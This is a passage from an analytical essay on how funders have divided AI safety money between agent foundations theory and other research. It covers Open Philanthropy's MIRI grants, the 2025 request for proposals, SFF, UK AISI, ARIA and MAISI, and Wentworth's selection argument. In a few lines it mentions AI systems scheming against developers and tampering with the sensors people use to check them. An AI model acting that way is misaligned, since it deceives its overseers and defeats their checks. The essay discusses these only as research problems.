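Whichever job the postdoc takes, they have friends in mathematics departments and could start these conversations now. Suppose the agent foundations group has one vacancy, and the postdoc persuades an equally able friend to take it instead of a job making AI more capable. The friend adds 2.5 in theory, the postdoc adds 0.82 in interpretability, and an AI company has one fewer mathematician to speed up its research.

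## How have funders set the balance?

The postdoc can take the agent foundations job only if someone funds it. Funders face the same choice on a larger scale, since they could spend the money for another theorist on an experimenter or a policy analyst instead. Several have published how much they gave, and a few have explained why.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 for one year instead. It explained the decision at length because it and others had found MIRI's work hard to assess.

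MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, all on agent foundations. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, so that Open Philanthropy could judge whether one more recruit was likely to contribute much. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up the four written papers, with two reading each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed these papers. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours studying how the research might make AI safer. His estimate that it had a 10 percent chance of helping came out a year after the review.

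Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper about software that checks proofs, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent unsupervised graduate student, and thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, which is now the scenario the postdoc should worry about most.

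The verdict on quality is weaker evidence than it looks. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If reviewers are unimpressed 90 percent of the time when there has been no progress and 70 percent of the time when there has, an unimpressed review raises the chance of no progress only from 50 to 56 percent. The outside reviewers also never saw MIRI's best result, logical induction. It was unpublished, and MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Dewey reviewed it.

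Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000 because it was unsure of its own assessment, wanted to recognize MIRI's early writing on alignment, hoped for better results from a new machine learning agenda, and thought MIRI deserved some payment for the time its staff had spent on the review. So only part of the grant was based on the chance that the theory would prove useful.

Another reason was that Open Philanthropy thought MIRI would attract people to AI safety without generally taking them from places where they would do more good, such as the top AI companies. If a MIRI recruit would otherwise have done no safety work, the field lost nothing when that person chose theory. That reasoning doesn't apply to the postdoc, who already has an offer from an AI company.

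In 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy (2017) attributes the increase largely to one review, in which a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety praised logical induction highly. Most of the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

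A committee set the size of Open Philanthropy's next two grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by combining its members' judgements. The 2019 grant was for $2.65 million over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019), and the 2020 grant was for $7.7 million, also over two years. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2020 that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as before. MIRI (2020) expected $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, including money still due from the 2019 grant, which was roughly 60 percent of its budget.

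Open Philanthropy's yearly support therefore rose almost ninefold in four years, while its stated view of the research changed little after 2017. The four grants total $14.6 million, but nobody has published how much of that paid for agent foundations. MIRI (2016) planned to spend even the first grant on both its agent foundations and machine learning agendas, and by 2017 it had also started its engineering-heavy programme. The amounts show that Open Philanthropy valued MIRI, but they are much weaker evidence of how much it valued one more theorist.

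### What the 2025 request wanted from theorists

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was choosing between research topics as well as organizations. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) announced a plan to spend about $40 million over five months across 21 areas of technical AI safety. It marked eight areas as favourites and warned that applications in three others would face a high bar. Theorists could apply in both of these groups and in the unmarked areas.

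In its guide to research areas, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) describes estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a network's internals as one of its favourite topics for people with strong theoretical backgrounds. ARC works on this problem.

The guide did not mark research on inductive biases. A network's inductive biases are the tendencies that make training produce one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. Theorists might use them to work out how likely training is to produce a model that schemes against its developers. The guide names singular learning theory as one starting point. It requires applicants to avoid assumptions that fail in realistic cases and to check their claims against real networks.

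Agent foundations was in the group with a high bar, at the end of an area called "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI". The guide suggested questions such as how to identify an agent, which kinds of superintelligent mind would remain stable when reflecting on themselves, and whether an AI system represents its goals separately from its beliefs. Applicants needed a strong record in philosophically difficult subjects, and the funder preferred some connection with experiments. The funder warned that the topic had historically had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that its staff might lack the expertise to recognize a useful proposal. It encouraged people considering more than one area to choose a different one.

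The guide gives the same warning, almost word for word, about designing more transparent networks, which belongs to interpretability, so the warning is less of a judgement on agent foundations than it seems. The request also says that its list favours areas its evaluators know and doesn't rank areas by importance.

The guide's general reason for preferring experiments is that a thorough experiment on today's language models is more sensible than mathematics wherever an experiment could settle the question. But no experiment can check every possible input. The guide predicts that theory will become more necessary as AI systems improve, because there will be more inputs to check and people may have reason to distrust the systems' answers.

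A shortage of money can't explain why there are so few theorists. According to MATS's fellowship listing, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the funder's technical team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. The $1.5 million that MIRI could have had in 2016 would have paid for four to six researchers, at $250,000 to $375,000 each. Even at the higher figure, ten more theorists would cost $3.75 million a year, or 2.5 percent of $150 million. The team's budget seems to have grown quickly. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, although that category is probably narrower than the one the 2025 figure covers.

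### Smaller private funders

Theorists don't need much computing power, so a small grant can support a lot of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on grants, has supported several small theory groups. It allocated $34.33 million in 2025, including about $29 million for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025).

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a method that resembles the postdoc's calculation. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that Tallinn and a group of recommenders estimate the marginal utility of giving money to each organization, and that the recommended amounts result from those estimates. The Agent Foundations Field Network was among the organizations recommended. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* also includes Timaeus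 and the Topos Institute, which works on applied mathematics, in a list made up mostly of evaluations, policy and biosecurity organizations.

A fund that compares every organization this way can support theory without deciding in advance how much to give it. But its estimates are opinions, and a recommender who doesn't understand a theory group's work will have trouble estimating its marginal utility. The Fund's 2026 round will probably distribute between $20 million and $40 million, according to Granted AI, a directory of grants.

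The Long-Term Future Fund gives smaller amounts. In 2020 it gave MIRI $100,000, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave MIRI $300,000. At MIRI's implied cost per researcher in 2016, $100,000 would pay for three to five months of one person's work. An independent theorist without an office or support staff might live on it for a year. Grants of this size can support an independent researcher between jobs, but they rarely offer enough security for someone like the postdoc to turn down a permanent post.

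### British public money

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The total later reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which works out to an average of about £450,000 per project if the 60 share the full £27 million.

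Much of this programme was for theorists. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the research areas from the most theoretical to the most empirical, beginning with information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economic theory and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory, with interpretability several places further down. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, UK AISI says it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". This was an attempt to correct the balance, but the theoretical areas listed don't include agent foundations.

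AISI's grants include theoretical work on how AI systems are trained and deployed. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the mathematics of incentives and information to study rules for deployed AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Existing methods can produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli hope to make the outcome easier to predict and then steer it towards aligned solutions. A probability theorist could work on their problem without first defining what an agent is.

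AISI assessed relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. The feasibility and actionability criteria favour researchers who can describe their project's steps in advance. Bergemann and Morris could do this, but describing the steps that led to logical induction would have been difficult in 2013.

Public programmes can also change quickly. When UK AISI announced the 60 grants, it expected to open another round in the summer. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it still expected to make other academic grants. A grant of up to £1 million can pay for a good two-year project, but a programme that needs ten years of serial time would need new funding several times.

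The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency for ambitious research, has done more for agent foundations. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) set out its aim of combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs to ensure that AI systems behave as intended. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 small projects, or "seeds", with budgets of up to £500,000 each. Most are on subjects such as formal verification (proving that software or hardware meets a specification). Others include Timaeus's work on singular learning theory and a project on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

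Two of the seeds support CORAL and Dovetail Research. In the September 2025 headcount, these groups employed seven of the eight people in agent foundations, so one government agency helps to pay for almost everyone the headcount found in the field. A third seed, for research on combining physical descriptions of a system with descriptions of its intentions, arguably counts as agent foundations too. The three seeds together cost at most £1.5 million.

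In August 2026 ARIA moved Mathematics for Safe AI into a broader portfolio called Trust Everything, Everywhere. According to Dalrymple's page, the whole remit continues and the change affected no active funding. But new theory proposals may now compete with a wider range of ideas, and researchers in a field that depends on one funder have reason to watch what the next round supports.

### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

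Coefficient Giving made the newest large commitment, putting an initial $10 million into the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). MAISI's scientific director and co-founder, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in July 2026 for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, as BetaKit reported in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*.

Tsimerman had worried about AI for years, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper classifying the ways it could kill everyone. Cohen (2026) reports in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* that Tsimerman had stopped taking graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, and that he took leave from Toronto to apply the formal methods of mathematics to safety at OpenAI. The institute launched in September, less than two months after the medal. It is unclear how he will divide his time between the institute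 and OpenAI.

*Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the people building the most advanced models. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Participants will hold seminars and form working groups, as in a university department, but will publish lecture notes and blog posts when peer review would be too slow.

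If a semester lasts four months, 30 people provide ten researcher-years. That is nearly as much as the 12 theorists in the 2025 headcount provide in a year, although newcomers will spend much of the time learning. The opportunity cost is also lower than the postdoc's, because a professor visiting for a semester mainly gives up teaching and ordinary mathematical research rather than a full-time job in interpretability. MAISI can therefore add theorists without taking many people from the rest of AI safety.

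The institute was set up to help people understand neural networks, so its subject is closer to interpretability than to agent foundations, though some visitors may well choose to study agents. Tsimerman told Be Giant that he wants to extract what a network has learned, and how it makes decisions, from the "pile of numbers" inside it. In a November Time article, *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, he argued for mathematical research on AI systems (Tsimerman, 2026).

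Other new programmes are similarly broad. The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* advertises two-year postdoctoral posts in mathematics for AI safety, which would suit the postdoc. Cryptographers and others founded RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence. They want to define AI safety exactly and then build systems that provably meet the definition, as cryptographers did for secrecy. That work is deconfusion, but it concerns the safety of whole systems rather than the nature of agents.

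### How much of the money is for agent foundations?

| Funding | Amount | Part for agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's four grants to MIRI, 2016–2020 | $14.6 million | An unknown part, since the grants supported MIRI's other work too |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 request | About $40 million planned | One topic within one of 21 areas, with a high bar |
| The Alignment Project | £27 million | No research area of its own |
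| ARIA's 15 seeds | Up to £7.5 million | Two or three seeds, at most £1.5 million |
| MAISI | $10 million at first | Possible, but not the stated aim |

These amounts cover different periods and some include experimental work, so their sum isn't the total funding for mathematics. But Coefficient Giving's $10 million for MAISI is several times the maximum ARIA could be paying for its agent foundations seeds. Funders have become much more willing to pay mathematicians, mainly for research on neural networks, proofs about software, and incentives.

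This affects the calculation in which another 22 theorists would make interpretability the better choice for the postdoc. If the new money brings in 22 people who study networks mathematically, agent foundations will still have eight people, and its break-even against interpretability will stay at about 7 percent. The newcomers would instead reduce what the postdoc could add at ARC or Timaeus.

### Does selection favour easy problems?

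Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares the field to a drunk who searches for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice spends a few months on how to make an AI system report what it knows when its sensors may be misleading people. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge their claims. He produces something small but tangible, and his funders keep paying him because they can see his progress.

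Funders can easily measure whether a new researcher has made progress, but they can hardly measure whether that progress will help humanity survive. If this leads hundreds of newcomers to choose problems that give early results, most of the field ends up working on such problems, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. Wentworth suspects that AI companies add to this by adopting whichever view of safety is most compatible with building AI quickly.

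He also thinks people turn away from hard problems on their own, before anyone selects against those who work on them. A newcomer notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check it, sees no way to begin, and returns to an easier version of the problem. In his experience, people with about the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc often do see a way to begin. He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through effective altruism student clubs, which mostly attract undergraduates, and would like physicists to form a community largely separate from the existing field.

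Wentworth works on theory himself, and he assumes in the post that most researchers are working on the wrong problems. His model would explain such an imbalance but can't show that there is one. He acknowledges that the easy problems could be the right ones.

In LessWrong's annual review, one critic of the post called much of this behaviour correct prioritization by tractability. If a year's work has a 1 percent chance of solving Alice's problem and a 20 percent chance of solving Bob's, Alice should continue only if her problem matters at least 20 times as much. Wentworth would answer that Bob's problem has almost no bearing on whether superintelligent AI is safe, so no chance of solving it, however high, would justify switching to it. They disagree about W, the importance weight, which the selection model can't determine.

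The critic also repeated the alignment researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. This is a good answer to anyone shocked by the average alignment paper, but it doesn't help much in deciding where researchers should work, because those few could still be in the wrong subject, or too few in the right one. Another reviewer found the post insightful but thought that researchers with good taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest part of the problem.

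The critic also said that Wentworth's account of recruits was wrong about the technical background of people at MATS. The programme now has a theory track, whose autumn 2026 session ran from 28 September to 4 December. MATS says the track is for problems that experiments on current models won't settle, and it looks for people who can already do hard formal work.

The grants fit the selection model only partly. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI for years after reviewers were unimpressed, and ARIA is paying for Kosoy's agenda even though few outsiders have used its results. Funders also favoured work on estimating rare misbehaviour in 2025, although it is a hard problem. But a researcher can test an estimate of rare misbehaviour on a small network within weeks, which isn't possible for a definition of agency. Funders seem to accept difficult research more readily when they can check its progress.

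### Judgement or a shortage of people?

Grantmakers may also have considered agent foundations carefully and decided that it deserves little money. The 2016 review supports this explanation, since Open Philanthropy spent far more effort on that review than a $500,000 grant would normally justify. It based its decision on relevance to deep learning and the pace of progress, not on the number of papers MIRI had published. The 2025 warning about tractability is consistent with the same view.

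But the judgement relies on very few people. In 2017 the funder more than doubled MIRI's yearly funding, mainly because of one favourable reader, and in 2025 it still doubted its ability to assess such proposals. Such a funder can be right to decline research that someone better able to judge it should fund. Suppose one agent foundations proposal in ten is worth five times as much as a typical interpretability grant, and the other nine are worth nothing. A funder that can't tell them apart should fund interpretability, because agent foundations grants would be worth half as much on average, but a funder that can identify the good proposal should fund it. The postdoc could therefore have a promising project even if the grantmaker's policy is sensible.

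The remaining explanation is that funders would pay for more theorists if they could find good ones. Many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point", according to University of Sydney's *Focus period* (2025), which announces a programme on the mathematics of AI safety. Far fewer may be ready to do the work. For Abram Demski's agent foundations stream, MATS describes a candidate's fit as roughly proportional to philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. By that measure, someone who rates 5 out of 10 in both is a better fit than someone who rates 9 in mathematics and 2 in philosophy (25 against 18). A programme that recruits only by mathematical distinction could easily miss the better candidate.

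Demski's own career counts against this explanation. He had helped produce the field's best-known result, but his announcement that he was leaving MIRI in 2024 included an appeal for funding. In 2016, MIRI expected to hire four to six more researchers if it had the money. At least some of the time, capable theorists have been available and funders have not paid for them.

The explanations also affect each other. A funder that discourages applications on agency will receive fewer of them, and may then conclude that there are few theorists to fund. Students who see few jobs will choose another subject, and the field will lose possible mentors. MIRI's decision to end its work probably had a similar effect, because outsiders could easily take it as a verdict on every theory of agents. A shortage of theorists in 2026 may partly result from judgements funders made years earlier.

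Coefficient Giving could provide useful evidence by publishing how many proposals it received in each of the 21 areas, how its reviewers scored them, and how many it funded. Receiving four good agency proposals and funding all of them would suggest a shortage of good proposals, while funding only two of 40 that reviewers considered competent would suggest there was no shortage. Because the request steered applicants away from agency, receiving few agency proposals would prove little by itself. A better test would be to set aside money for agent foundations for several years and see whether good researchers applied.

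Somebody could test the funders' judgement by giving old proposals to new reviewers without revealing which had been funded. The panel should include machine learning researchers and theorists from outside alignment who understand the mathematics but have no stake in the field. If the new reviewers also gave the agent foundations proposals low scores for relevance, the funders' judgement would look sound. If the new scores were much higher, the funders' decisions probably came from a lack of expertise.

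If Wentworth's explanation is right, then among projects that reviewers rated equally important at the start, funders should be more likely to renew those with early visible results, even when experts later decide those results didn't matter. Testing this would take at least five years of records, which would have to include people like Alice, who left before applying for a second grant, and their reasons for leaving. If most of them had concluded that the problem was hopeless, more generous renewals wouldn't have kept them, but if they had run out of money while they still had ideas, longer grants might have.

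MAISI's first semester will provide some evidence sooner. If it struggles to fill 30 places with good mathematicians, the supply of people is a limit even when money is plentiful. If it fills them easily, it will matter how many visitors are still working on alignment a year later, and whether any who become interested in the theory of agents can get funding.
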